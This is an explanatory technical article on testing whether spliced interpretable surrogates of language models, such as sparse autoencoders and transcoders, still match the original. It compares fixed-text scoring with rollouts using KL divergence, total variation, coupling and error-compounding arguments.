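# Testing whether a language model surrogate still matches the original when it generates text

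## What a spliced surrogate is, and two ways to test it

An interpretable surrogate is a copy of a trained language model in which researchers have replaced one or more internal components with simpler parts that a person can read. Surrogates come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by the computations inside it. The replacement is never exact in practice, so anyone who reasons from the surrogate needs to know how closely it matches the original model. The usual check runs both models on existing text and compares their predictions of each next word. But people mostly use language models to write new text, where each word the model produces becomes part of its own input. A surrogate that does well on existing text can still diverge from the original when it runs on its own output.

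### From a context to a text

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous words. The model reads a context (the text so far) and assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The network produces a raw score, or logit, for each token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to one. In the textbook's example, the context is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary has only four tokens. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

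Generating text requires a rule for picking one token from the list. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "all", so, as Jurafsky and Martin note, the same model with the same context gives the same string every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so it picks "all" about 44% of the time and "that" about 8%. The temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax, controls how strongly sampling favors the more probable tokens. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Under any of these rules, the new token joins the context and the network runs again on the longer context. Repeating this cycle produces a continuation called a rollout.

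### The parts that researchers swap in

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and updates it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, which processes each token's vector separately. Both sublayers add their outputs to the residual stream. The values the network computes on a given input are called its activations. They are hard to interpret, partly because a single MLP neuron tends to fire on many unrelated concepts.

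A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), an encoder multiplies the activation vector *x* by a matrix to get a score for each dictionary entry, or latent. A rule called TopK keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the rest to zero. A decoder then adds up the vectors of the remaining latents, each scaled by its score, to produce the reconstruction *x̂*. Training minimises the squared distance between *x* and *x̂*. Other versions drop TopK and instead penalise the total size of the scores. The largest dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained, on activations from GPT-4, had 16 million latents. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one thing a person can name, but a few dictionary entries rarely add up to exactly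 *x*.

A transcoder has much the same build and a different target. Where the autoencoder has to return its own input, the transcoder takes the input of an MLP sublayer and has to produce what the MLP would have produced. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained theirs to minimise

‖MLP(*x*) − TC(*x*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where TC(*x*) is the transcoder's output, *z* lists how strongly each of its features fires, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. One feature that they examined, in a transcoder for the small model GPT-2, responds most to tokens such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", and seems to be a detector for Polish surnames. There is also a cross-layer kind, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used: each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs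 of that layer and every later one. The language model stays frozen while a transcoder trains on up to billions of tokens, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). The transcoder therefore learns from the original model's activations on existing text, and never from the activations of the surrogate that it will become part of.

Splicing means putting such a part into the running model. With an autoencoder, the network computes an activation, the autoencoder reconstructs it, and the later layers receive the reconstruction instead. With a transcoder, the transcoder replaces the MLP and its output goes into the residual stream. The rest of the network keeps its weights. A single splice gets undistorted input from the layers below it, but when there are several, the higher ones receive activations that the lower ones have already distorted. Ameisen and colleagues, who replaced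 all the MLPs of a model at once, warn that their transcoders then run on inputs unlike their training data, and that reconstruction errors can compound from layer to layer.

### Measuring one prediction

Good reconstruction inside the network does not guarantee good predictions at its output. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested transcoders on Gemma 3 4B, an open model, against a simpler replacement that kept only the most active MLP neurons and passed their output through one trained linear map. The simpler replacement reconstructed the MLP's output substantially worse, but its predictions were closer to the original model's. A tester who cares about what the model outputs should therefore compare the two next-token distributions, *P* from the original and *Q* from the surrogate.

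Suppose that the context is "The door was" and the vocabulary has three tokens.

| Token | *P* (original) | *Q* (surrogate) | *P* × ln(*P*/*Q*) | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| locked | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.243 | 0.2 |
| open | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.153 | 0.2 |
| red | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.4 |

Cross-entropy loss needs an actual text. At each position it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really comes next:

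loss = −ln *Q*(next token)

If the text continues with "locked", the original's loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.511 and the surrogate's is −ln 0.4 = 0.916, a difference of 0.405. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) calls this rise in loss the splice cost. A tester has to subtract the original's loss because even a surrogate with a perfect reconstruction would have that much loss. If the text had continued with "open", the surrogate's loss would be 0.693 and the original's 1.204, for a splice cost of −0.511. The surrogate would look better than the original, even though its predictions would differ from the original's exactly as much as before. Loss measures how well a model predicts the text, so it reflects resemblance to the original only indirectly, through averages over many positions.

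Per-token KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence at one position) leaves the text's next token out of it and compares the two distributions whole:

KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*w*) ln [*P*(*w*) / *Q*(*w*)]

Here the sum over the vocabulary is 0.090 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. KL is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. It equals the average splice cost when the next token comes from the original's distribution. Swapping the two models changes the value only slightly here, to KL(*Q*‖*P*) = 0.093, but can change it a lot in other cases.

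Total variation distance is half the summed absolute difference:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*w*) − *Q*(*w*)|

That gives a distance of 0.2 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). One minus the distance, 0.8, is the highest rate at which a tester could make tokens sampled from the two models agree by sharing random numbers between them. The average of this rate over positions is the expected acceptance rate.

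KL and total variation can rank surrogates differently. Suppose another surrogate gives "locked" 0.65, "open" 0.349 and "red" 0.001. Its total variation distance from the original is 0.099, half the earlier figure, but its KL is 0.367, four times the earlier one. The KL is high because of "red", which the original would produce one time in ten and this surrogate one time in a thousand. KL rises sharply when a surrogate nearly rules out something the original would sometimes write, while total variation measures only how much probability has moved.

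### One sentence through both tests

We can extend the example to the sentence "The door was locked so she knocked" by adding a few more words to the vocabulary. Both models rule out these added words directly after "The door was".

Fixed-text scoring feeds this sentence to both models and compares their predictions at each position. It is also called teacher forcing, a term from training, where the model is always given the correct preceding text instead of its own guesses. Dunefsky and colleagues score a transcoder this way. They measure the original model's mean loss on a large dataset, replace its MLP with the transcoder, measure the loss again and take the difference.

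In the example, the first comparison comes after "The door was", where the tester records a KL of 0.090 and a splice cost of 0.405. The surrogate's top choice is "open", but this doesn't affect later comparisons, because the next word in the text is "locked" and both models are then given "The door was locked". If the KL is 0.01 at each of the remaining three words, the average over the four positions is 0.030, and the surrogate looks close to the original.

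Some errors still carry over from one token to later ones in fixed-text scoring. Attention reads the activations of earlier tokens, which the splice has altered in the surrogate, so a bad reconstruction at "door" can spoil the prediction after "locked". Fixed-text scoring captures these errors, as well as errors that compound from layer to layer. It doesn't capture the effect of a wrong word chosen by the surrogate, because that word never enters the text the surrogate reads.

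For a rollout, the tester gives both models only "The door was" and lets each continue with greedy decoding. The original writes "locked so she knocked", and the surrogate writes "open so she entered". The first divergent token is "open", and every later token is generated from a different context in each model. "Entered" may therefore not be a separate error, since the original might well have written it too after "The door was open so she". The surrogate's average KL is only 0.030, but one different word changed the door from locked to open.

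Here the original could also have produced "open", since it gives that continuation a probability of 0.3. Over a longer rollout, the surrogate can reach an off-path prefix, a context that the original would rarely produce. Fixed-text scoring covers such contexts only if the test text happens to contain them, and the spliced parts may not have been trained on anything like them. How quickly small differences build up depends on the length of the text.

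The decoding rule determines which differences a rollout can show. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely word. The surrogate that all but ruled out "red" had a KL four times as large as the milder surrogate's, but it still ranks "locked" first, so its greedy rollout would match the original's at this position. The milder surrogate's would not, because its top word changed. Sampling can show differences anywhere in the distribution, but it adds noise. Two independent draws from the original would agree on this word only 46% of the time (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), while one draw from the original and one from the milder surrogate would agree 40% of the time. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the original's own randomness, its noise floor. A tester who didn't also compare the original with itself would wrongly attribute all of the disagreement to the splice.

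### Who needs which test

Explaining a single prediction mostly doesn't require rollouts. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, build a local replacement model to explain why a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that a full replacement model puts reconstructions in place of every MLP output, while a local one corrects each reconstruction by its own error and so keeps the original outputs. The local model therefore matches the original exactly on that prompt, and scoring its output would be pointless. It may still reach that output by a different mechanism, so Ameisen and colleagues perturb features and check whether the original responds as the explanation predicts. The corrections are specific to that prompt, so they don't help with text that hasn't been written yet.

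The situation is different for someone who studies a full replacement model as a proxy to predict what the original will do. If the prediction concerns the next token on ordinary text, fixed-text scoring is the right test. The largest replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues built for an 18-layer network matched the original's top choice on only half of a set of deliberately non-trivial prompts. If the prediction concerns a whole answer, such as whether the original will refuse a request or which option it will recommend, the tester has to compare rollouts by meaning, because a surrogate that writes "shut" where the original writes "locked" has diverged without misleading anyone.

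The risk is greatest for a user who runs the surrogate in place of the original, perhaps so that people can inspect the system's computations while it works. Every token in the context after the prompt then comes from the surrogate, and the original isn't there to correct errors. A fixed-text score is weak evidence for that use. Testing for it requires rollouts with the intended length and decoding settings, on prompts like those the system will receive.

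## Scoring the surrogate on fixed text

Papers that release a surrogate usually report a fixed-text score, because it only requires running each model once over existing text. The score's meaning depends on how much of the original the testers replaced, which metric they calculated and what text they used. Depending on these choices, the same surrogate can look nearly perfect or badly damaged.

### One layer or all of them

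The simplest protocol replaces one component and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Gao and colleagues tested their GPT-4 autoencoder this way, five-sixths of the way through the network. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of Google's open Gemma 3 models, but it also scores autoencoders by inserting them one at a time. A component replaced on its own receives undistorted input, so its score is weak evidence about a surrogate in which every MLP is replaced by a transcoder.

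A tester who replaces every MLP can supply the transcoders' inputs in two ways. In the clean version, the tester first runs the original model and stores each MLP's input. Each transcoder then reads the stored input for its MLP, and its output goes into the surrogate's residual stream. Errors still accumulate in that stream and reach the attention layers and the final prediction, but they don't affect the transcoders' inputs. In the other version, each transcoder reads the surrogate's own residual stream, including the errors.

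Suppose, as a toy example, that every transcoder adds one unit of error plus 10% of any distortion in its input. If all the errors point the same way, the clean version ends with 10 units after ten layers and the other version with about 16. After forty layers, the totals are 40 and about 443. Real errors point in different directions and partly cancel, so these numbers aren't a forecast, but they show why a clean score can make a deep surrogate look more accurate than it is. The effect occurs in GPT-2 small, where splicing an autoencoder into an early layer tends to raise the reconstruction error of the autoencoders above it.

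Only the second version can generate text by itself, since the clean one needs the original model to supply activations for every new token. For autoencoders on the residual stream, the clean version gives the same score as the last splice alone, because each reconstruction overwrites the whole stream and the last one erases the errors of all the others.

The training protocol also matters, because a surrogate's score under that protocol may not carry over to another one. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a small model's weights into parts instead of approximating its activations. They report that a mismatch between the training and evaluation protocols harms their method less than it harms methods trained end to end (on the model's final output).

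### Error terms

The local replacement models of Ameisen and colleagues, which match the original exactly on one prompt, rely on error terms. The error term for a transcoder at one position is

*e* = MLP(*x*) − TC(*x*)

Adding *e* to the transcoder's output gives MLP(*x*), however bad the transcoder is. Even a transcoder that always output zero would get a per-token KL of zero, because *e* would then be the MLP's entire output.

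When the surrogate writes a new token, the only way to get an error term for it is to run the original MLP on that token, and then the original is producing the text. To test the surrogate on new text, a tester therefore has to leave the error terms out. Their size still shows how much of each layer's output the transcoder missed.

### Reconstruction error

The cheapest number compares activations and ignores predictions. Testers usually report the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which divides the mean squared reconstruction error by the error from always guessing the average activation:

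FVU = E‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / E‖*x* − *x̄*‖²

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and a score of 1 means it is no better than guessing the average. Some papers report one minus this score and call it explained variance. For a transcoder, the activation being reconstructed is the MLP's output.

Within one family of autoencoders, reconstruction error is a decent guide to KL and added loss (the increase in loss from the splice, averaged over the text). Gao and colleagues found that it follows a clean power law with both when sparsity is fixed and only the dictionary size changes. This relationship can fail when something else changes, such as the number of active latents at test time. It also doesn't hold across locations in the network. McDougall and colleagues found roughly the same FVU for autoencoders on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, but added loss was consistently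 higher on the residual stream. This is likely because a residual-stream splice replaces everything the model has computed so far, while an error in an MLP's output distorts only one contribution to the stream.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that pruned neurons had lower KL than transcoders but worse reconstruction, and that the lower KL depended on a trained linear map. Without the map, the neurons had high KL and an FVU above 1, worse than transcoders on both measures, as Ameisen and colleagues had found. Training one map per layer brought KL below that of the transcoders. Adding more trainable corrections, such as a direct linear path from the layer's input, improved FVU but not KL. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct doesn't affect the model's behavior.

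That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison wasn't quite even. The linear maps were trained partly on KL, whereas standard transcoder training targets only reconstruction. A fairer test would give the transcoders similar training on KL. Either way, FVU is a poor basis for choosing between different kinds of surrogate.

Good reconstruction is also poor evidence that a surrogate's parts are meaningful. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with some weights held at or near their random starting values. These explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for fully trained autoencoders. In a separate test on artificial data built from 3,200 known features of widely varying frequency, three of four autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, namely the most frequent ones.

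### Loss recovered and compute recovered

Added loss is measured in nats, and it's hard to tell whether a rise of 0.2 nats is large. Many papers therefore turn it into a percentage by comparing it with the damage from deleting the component outright, usually by setting its activations to zero:

loss recovered = 1 − (surrogate's loss − original's loss) / (loss after deletion − original's loss)

The 16-million-latent autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 in 2024 scored 98.2% on this measure. They reported that figure in a footnote and argued for a different measure, which is the computing power needed to train an ordinary language model to the same loss as GPT-4 with the autoencoder spliced in. This took 10% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-4. Splicing in just one autoencoder therefore lost less than 2% by the first measure but 90% by the second.

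The two figures can both be right because loss recovered is measured against a very weak baseline. Setting the whole residual stream to zero in the middle of a model erases everything the lower layers computed from the text, so the upper layers have nothing to base a prediction on. For comparison, a model that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats. As Gao and colleagues point out, even a very poor reconstruction scores well against this baseline.

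The baseline also changes with the component, so surrogates that predict the text equally well can have different scores. Suppose two splices each add 0.1 nats to the loss. If one replaces the residual stream, and deleting the stream would add 10 nats, the loss recovered is 99%. If the other replaces a single MLP, and deleting that MLP would add only 0.3 nats, the loss recovered is 67%.

A second problem is that loss recovered treats every nat as equal, although the last few tenths of a nat are by far the most expensive to gain in training. Suppose that a family of models follows the curve

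loss = 1.7 + 0.3 × (*C*/*C*₀)^−0.15

where *C* is the training compute, *C*₀ is the compute that the strongest model used, and 1.7 nats is the loss that no amount of compute removes. The table applies the same splice cost to the strongest model and to a much weaker one. All the numbers are invented, and the loss after deletion is 12 nats for both.

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Original's loss | 2.0 | 3.5 |
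| Surrogate's loss | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Added loss | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Loss recovered | 98.0% | 97.6% |
| Compute recovered | 3% | 50% |

The strong model's surrogate scores slightly higher on loss recovered. Measured in compute, however, it has lost nearly all of the strong model's advantage over lower-compute models, while the weak model's surrogate has lost half. If a paper reports only loss recovered, readers can't work this out, because they also need the original model's loss and the deletion baseline.

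Calculating compute recovered requires a curve fitted to models like the original that were trained with different amounts of compute, and outsiders rarely have such a curve for a commercial model. The measure also depends only on loss, so it misses any difference that loss doesn't reflect. And a surrogate with the same loss as a model trained with a tenth of the compute may not behave like that model, because the surrogate's errors come from bad reconstructions, which may occur in quite different places from the smaller model's gaps in knowledge.

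A fidelity score should be reported with the surrogate's sparsity. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent, by having an entry for each activation, but we would learn nothing about the model's structure from it. Reconstruction also becomes trivial when the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions in the activation. McDougall and colleagues plot fidelity against the average number of active latents so that readers can compare surrogates at the same sparsity.

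An advantage of these scores is that they are repeatable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compared four variants of an autoencoder, each trained with three random seeds. The same variant scored best on KL and the four core reconstruction measures for every seed. On nine other measures, including several that test how well individual latents track known concepts, the best variant was different for each seed. A difference in KL between two surrogates is therefore probably not due to chance in training, though this doesn't show that the surrogate with the lower KL would also do better in a rollout.

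### Loss or the whole distribution

Researchers disagree about whether a surrogate should match the original's whole next-token distribution or only its loss. The argument for matching the distribution is that a faithful copy should preserve the probability of every token, not just the one that came next. Shabalin and Piotrowski use KL divergence because they want a replacement model that explains the original's behavior on its own and reacts to interventions as the original would.

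The case for loss is that parts of the original's distribution may not be worth copying. If the original gives the correct next word a much higher probability than the surrogate does, the surrogate has probably lost something the original had learned. If they differ only in how they divide the remaining probability among wrong words, the difference may be mostly noise from training. An autoencoder that reproduced such noise would use up dictionary entries without explaining anything of interest.

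KL partly addresses this objection because it weights each token by the original's probability, so it mostly ignores changes to tokens that were unlikely under the original. Some wrong words also matter, because when the original gives a wrong word high probability, someone studying its mistakes needs a surrogate that does the same.

The two measures can disagree even after averaging over a great deal of text. If *D* is the distribution that the text's own next words follow, then at each position

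average splice cost = KL(*D*‖*Q*) − KL(*D*‖*P*)

The average splice cost is the surrogate's distance from the text minus the original's. It can be zero for two quite different models if they are equally far from the text. In the earlier example, the original gives "locked", "open" and "red" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 after "The door was", and the surrogate gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Suppose human writers choose these words 50%, 40% and 10% of the time. The average splice cost is then −0.002 nats, so the surrogate is as good as the original by this measure, even though the KL between the models is 0.090 nats.

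KL is therefore the better measure for anyone who cares about rollouts. Sampling draws from the whole distribution, so a surrogate that has moved probability from "locked" to "open" will write "open" more often, whatever the effect on its loss. Added loss is still useful for checking whether the splice has made the model worse at predicting text.

### Which text

Most published scores come from text that resembles the training data. McDougall and colleagues ran their fidelity tests on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens (about 2.1 million positions) from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text. They left out special tokens, such as the one that marks the start of a sequence. Shabalin and Piotrowski used FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and discarded the first two positions of each sequence. These exclusions can noticeably change a score because the first token in a context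 often has far larger activations than any other and can dominate an average. Scores for two surrogates are therefore comparable only if the testers excluded the same positions.

A surrogate of a chat assistant will process different text from this. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues further trained their existing autoencoders on conversations, with user prompts from two public collections and answers that the Gemma models had generated. The training data therefore included the original's own rollouts, and a tester can score the autoencoders on new rollouts of the same kind.

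Scoring on the original's output also has a mathematical advantage. If the tester samples the text from the original at a temperature of 1, *D* and *P* are the same, so loss and KL give the same expected score, although KL is less noisy. With greedy decoding or a low temperature, the text no longer follows *P*, and the two measures differ again.

Even so, every context in such a test is one that the original reached, so off-path prefixes stay rare.

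Context length is easier to overlook. An autoencoder can do well at the lengths it trained on and fail beyond them, and Gao and colleagues used contexts of only 64 tokens in all their experiments. In residual-stream autoencoders for GPT-2 small that had trained on 128-token stretches of web text, reconstruction error and added loss rose steeply after roughly the first 128 tokens, and many more latents became active. The early layers got worse the most, while one late layer still did well until about 200 tokens.

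McDougall and colleagues used much longer sequences, but they averaged their scores over all positions, which can hide a decline toward the end. A tester who plans to generate 2,000 tokens should score the surrogate on texts at least that long and plot KL against position. If KL rises with position on fixed text, rollouts will have the same problem, in addition to any drift that the surrogate's own words cause.

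### What counts as a large KL

KL has no obvious scale, so a value is hard to interpret on its own. Comparing the original with itself on fixed text gives a noise floor of almost zero, because no sampling is involved, so any real surrogate will exceed it. A more useful reference is the KL between two models that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and usually the order of the training data. Such models have roughly the same ability but aren't copies. If a surrogate's KL from the original is higher than a retrained model's would be, it is hard to call the surrogate a close match.

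Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) estimated this distance and several others in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*. For the comparisons that involve training, they used Pythia, a family of open models released with many training checkpoints, and for the rest they used popular downloadable models.

| Models compared | KL, bits per byte of text |
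|---|---|
| Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Pythia 410M, different seeds | about 0.1 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 0.15 to 1.7 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 (median) |
| Before and after 8-bit quantization | 0.44 (median) |
| Random pairs of the same model type | 0.95 (median) |
| Random pairs of any type | 2.2 (median) |

At about four bytes per token, the figure for different seeds comes to 0.4 bits, or 0.28 nats, per token. Both the conversion and the underlying estimate are rough. Kishino and colleagues calculated the probability that each model gave to each of 10,000 passages. They then inferred KL from how much the differences between models varied across passages, rather than by comparing full next-token distributions.

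Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. Taken literally, the table means that 8-bit quantization changes a model about four times as much as retraining it from scratch. The two rows cover different models, which may explain part of the gap, but the estimation method may also be responsible. A tester shouldn't assume that converting the units makes a surrogate's directly calculated KL comparable with the values in this table.

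Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, calculated per-token KL directly, for five seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Tokens in the middle of their ranking have a KL of about 0.41, which would be 0.28 nats if their logarithms are in base two. Both papers suggest a few tenths of a nat per token for small models. Seeds of the larger models grew more alike later in training, whereas seeds of the smallest ended about as far apart as they began. A reference value from a small model would therefore be too lenient for a large one.

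By this standard, a surrogate of a small Pythia model with an average KL of 0.05 nats would be considerably closer to its original than a retrained model is, and one with a KL of 1 nat would be much further away. Passing this test doesn't show much, since nobody would treat one seed as a readable copy of another. Few people can run it on a large model, because a second seed costs as much to train as the first. A smaller model from the same family can replace the second seed if it uses the same tokenizer, which Fehlauer and colleagues note is required for token-level KL. This version of the test is easier to pass, and a surrogate fails it if it is further from the original than the smaller model is.

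## How small per-token differences add up over a sequence

A fixed-text score averages over single positions, but a surrogate may write a thousand tokens in a row when it answers a question. Even if the average KL is as small as 0.004 nats per token, the two models' whole continuations may not be close. How close they are depends on how the per-token differences combine and on what the surrogate does after it writes something the original wouldn't have written.

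### The chain rule

A language model gives a continuation a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. For three tokens,

*P*(*y*₁*y*₂*y*₃) = *P*(*y*₁) × *P*(*y*₂ | *y*₁) × *P*(*y*₃ | *y*₁*y*₂)

and longer continuations follow the same pattern. Logarithms turn products into sums, so ln[*P*(*y*)/*Q*(*y*)] has one term per token. Sequence KL is the average of this sum over continuations sampled from the original. At any given prefix, the average of the next token's term is simply the per-token KL there. Therefore

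sequence KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ E[per-token KL(*P*‖*Q*)]

where the sum runs over positions and the prefixes in each average come from *P*. This is an exact identity, and it holds however strongly the tokens depend on one another. If a tester samples 1,000-token continuations from the original and finds an average of 0.004 nats per token, the sequence KL is 4 nats, apart from sampling error.

The identity also means that minimising next-token loss on real text is the same as minimising the KL from the distribution of real texts to the distribution the model samples from, as *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) points out. This answers the common complaint that teacher forcing trains a model on single predictions and ignores generation.

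In the door example, the surrogate has a KL of 0.090 after "The door was". Suppose that its KL at the next word is 0.01 after "locked" or "red" but 0.5 after "open". The original writes these words with probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, so the sequence KL over two words is

0.090 + 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.247

The bad predictions after "open" count for 30%, because the original goes there 30% of the time.

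### What the average leaves out

Published scores are mostly per-token averages over web pages or pretraining text, which the original didn't write. Multiplying such an average by 1,000 doesn't give the KL between the two models' distributions over 1,000-token continuations, because prefixes occur at different frequencies in the test text than in the original's output. The score would be too high if the test text contained more open doors than that output, and too low if it contained fewer.

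Multiplying by length also assumes that the average error per token is the same in long texts as in short ones. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) tested this on two sizes of GPT-2 by comparing the error on sentences of each length with the average token error times that length. The actual error was larger, and the gap widened for longer sentences. An average over all text can therefore understate the total error for long outputs, which matter most in a rollout test.

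The decoding rule has to match too. Under greedy decoding, each model puts all its probability on one continuation, so the sequence KL is zero if the two continuations are identical and infinite otherwise.

A more serious omission is the opposite direction. The chain rule for KL(*Q*‖*P*) has the same form, but its prefixes come from the surrogate. If the KLs at the second word are the same in both directions, the total for the door example is

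0.093 + 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.348

This total is higher mainly because the surrogate writes "open" more often and predicts badly after doing so. Scoring the surrogate on the original's output can't measure the total, because its weights depend on what the surrogate writes.

The gap between the directions can be much larger. Suppose that at every token the surrogate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a repetitive loop it never leaves, while the original has a 1 in a million chance and would leave the loop at once. On the original's text, the surrogate's KL is about 0.001 nats per token, because it has moved only a thousandth of its probability. But about 63% of the surrogate's 1,000-token rollouts end up in a loop, and a tester who used only the original's text has seen almost no prefixes from inside a loop.

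### From nats to a difference in behavior

Four nats is hard to interpret without converting it to total variation distance, this time between the distributions over whole continuations. That distance caps the change in any behavior. If it is 0.2 and the original refuses a request 10% of the time, the surrogate refuses at most 30% of the time. Two standard inequalities give an upper limit on it:

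Pinsker: TV ≤ √(KL/2)

Bretagnolle–Huber: TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

Pinsker's is tighter when KL is small but gives no information from 2 nats upward, as *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) notes, since total variation can't exceed 1 anyway. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound, which *On f-Divergences* (2018) describes as its counterpart, always stays below 1. At 0.004 nats per token they give these limits:

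| Tokens | Sequence KL | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 250 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 2 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 4 | no limit | 0.99 |

After 1,000 tokens, then, a tester who knows only the average KL can't rule out that the two models write almost entirely different texts, but the actual difference may be much smaller. Suppose the original gives a certain kind of answer 4% of the time, and the surrogate almost never gives it because it makes 20 of the answer's tokens 5 nats less likely each. That alone adds about 4 nats to the sequence KL (0.04 × 100), but the total variation distance is only 0.04. If the 4 nats instead come from a thousand small, independent differences, the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for a text is roughly normally distributed, and the distance is about 0.84. A judge who knew both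 probabilities could then tell which model had written a text about 92% of the time.

The bounds also constrain the surrogate's own rollouts, because total variation is the same in both directions. In the loop example, the sequence KL is about 1 nat, so the distance is at most 0.80, and the surrogate can't fall into loops in more than about 80% of its rollouts. The bound limits how often the surrogate strays, but not how bad its text is when it does.

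*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh, 2026) reports the value of 0.004 for a quantized version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that most users would consider nearly identical to the original. Few spliced surrogates come close to that value.

### How long two rollouts can stay together

The same quantized model has an expected acceptance rate of 0.994. This number comes from maximal coupling, a way of sampling from two distributions together so that the results agree as often as possible. In the door example, the models share a probability of 0.4 for "locked", 0.3 for "open" and 0.1 for "red", which adds up to 0.8. With probability 0.8, the tester draws one word from this shared part and uses it for both models. Otherwise, the tester uses each model's leftover probability, which is all on "locked" for the original and all on "open" for the surrogate,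 so every mismatch pairs those two words. Each model's output, taken alone, still follows its exact distribution.

If the agreement rate is 99% at every position, the first mismatch comes on average at the 100th token. Half of all rollouts have diverged by token 69, and about one in 23,000 reaches token 1,000 without a mismatch. At 99.4%, the average rises to about 167 tokens. Two independently sampled texts would diverge much sooner, even if both came from the original.

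Coupling gives another upper limit on total variation, which can't exceed the chance that coupled samples differ. For the quantized model, this limit is 0.06 after ten tokens, less than half of Pinsker's. After 1,000 tokens it is 0.998, slightly higher than the Bretagnolle–Huber limit. A tester who has both scores can use whichever limit is lower.

Until the first mismatch, both models receive the same text, so scores measured on fixed text still describe them fairly well. The agreement rate doesn't show whether the mismatch is a harmless synonym or the start of a different answer.

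### The cost of an error that lasts

Imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's decisions step by step, has the same structure. In its simplest form, behavior cloning, the learner trains only on situations the expert encountered. A self-driving car trained this way may drift slightly toward the edge of the road, where it has no examples to follow, and then drift further. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) shows that teacher forcing is behavior cloning with contexts as the situations and tokens as the decisions.

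Ross and Bagnell proved the classic bound for this setting in 2010. Suppose the learner makes an error with average probability ε per step in situations the expert would reach. If it recovers from each error immediately, it makes about *T*ε errors in *T* steps. But if an error leads it to an unfamiliar situation, it may get every remaining step wrong. This can start at any of the *T* steps and cause at most *T* errors, so the expected total is at most *T*²ε. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that Ross and Bagnell found a problem with only three states where errors do grow quadratically.

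Over 500 tokens with an error rate of 0.001 per token, a surrogate that recovers immediately after each error makes 0.5 errors on average. If it never recovers, the average is about 107. The bound for this case is 250 because it counts every error as if it started at the first token. Without recovery, 61% of rollouts have no errors and the other 39% average about 270. If the surrogate has a 5% chance of recovering at each token after an error, the average is about 9. The fixed-text score is the same in all three cases, so a tester can't use it to tell which one applies.

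### Exposure bias and self-recovery

Bengio and colleagues in 2015 and Ranzato and colleagues in 2016 raised the same worry about text generation, because teacher forcing never shows a model its own text. Many researchers assumed that this mismatch between training and generation, called exposure bias, made generated text steadily worse. They proposed a series of training methods to avoid it long before anyone had measured the effect.

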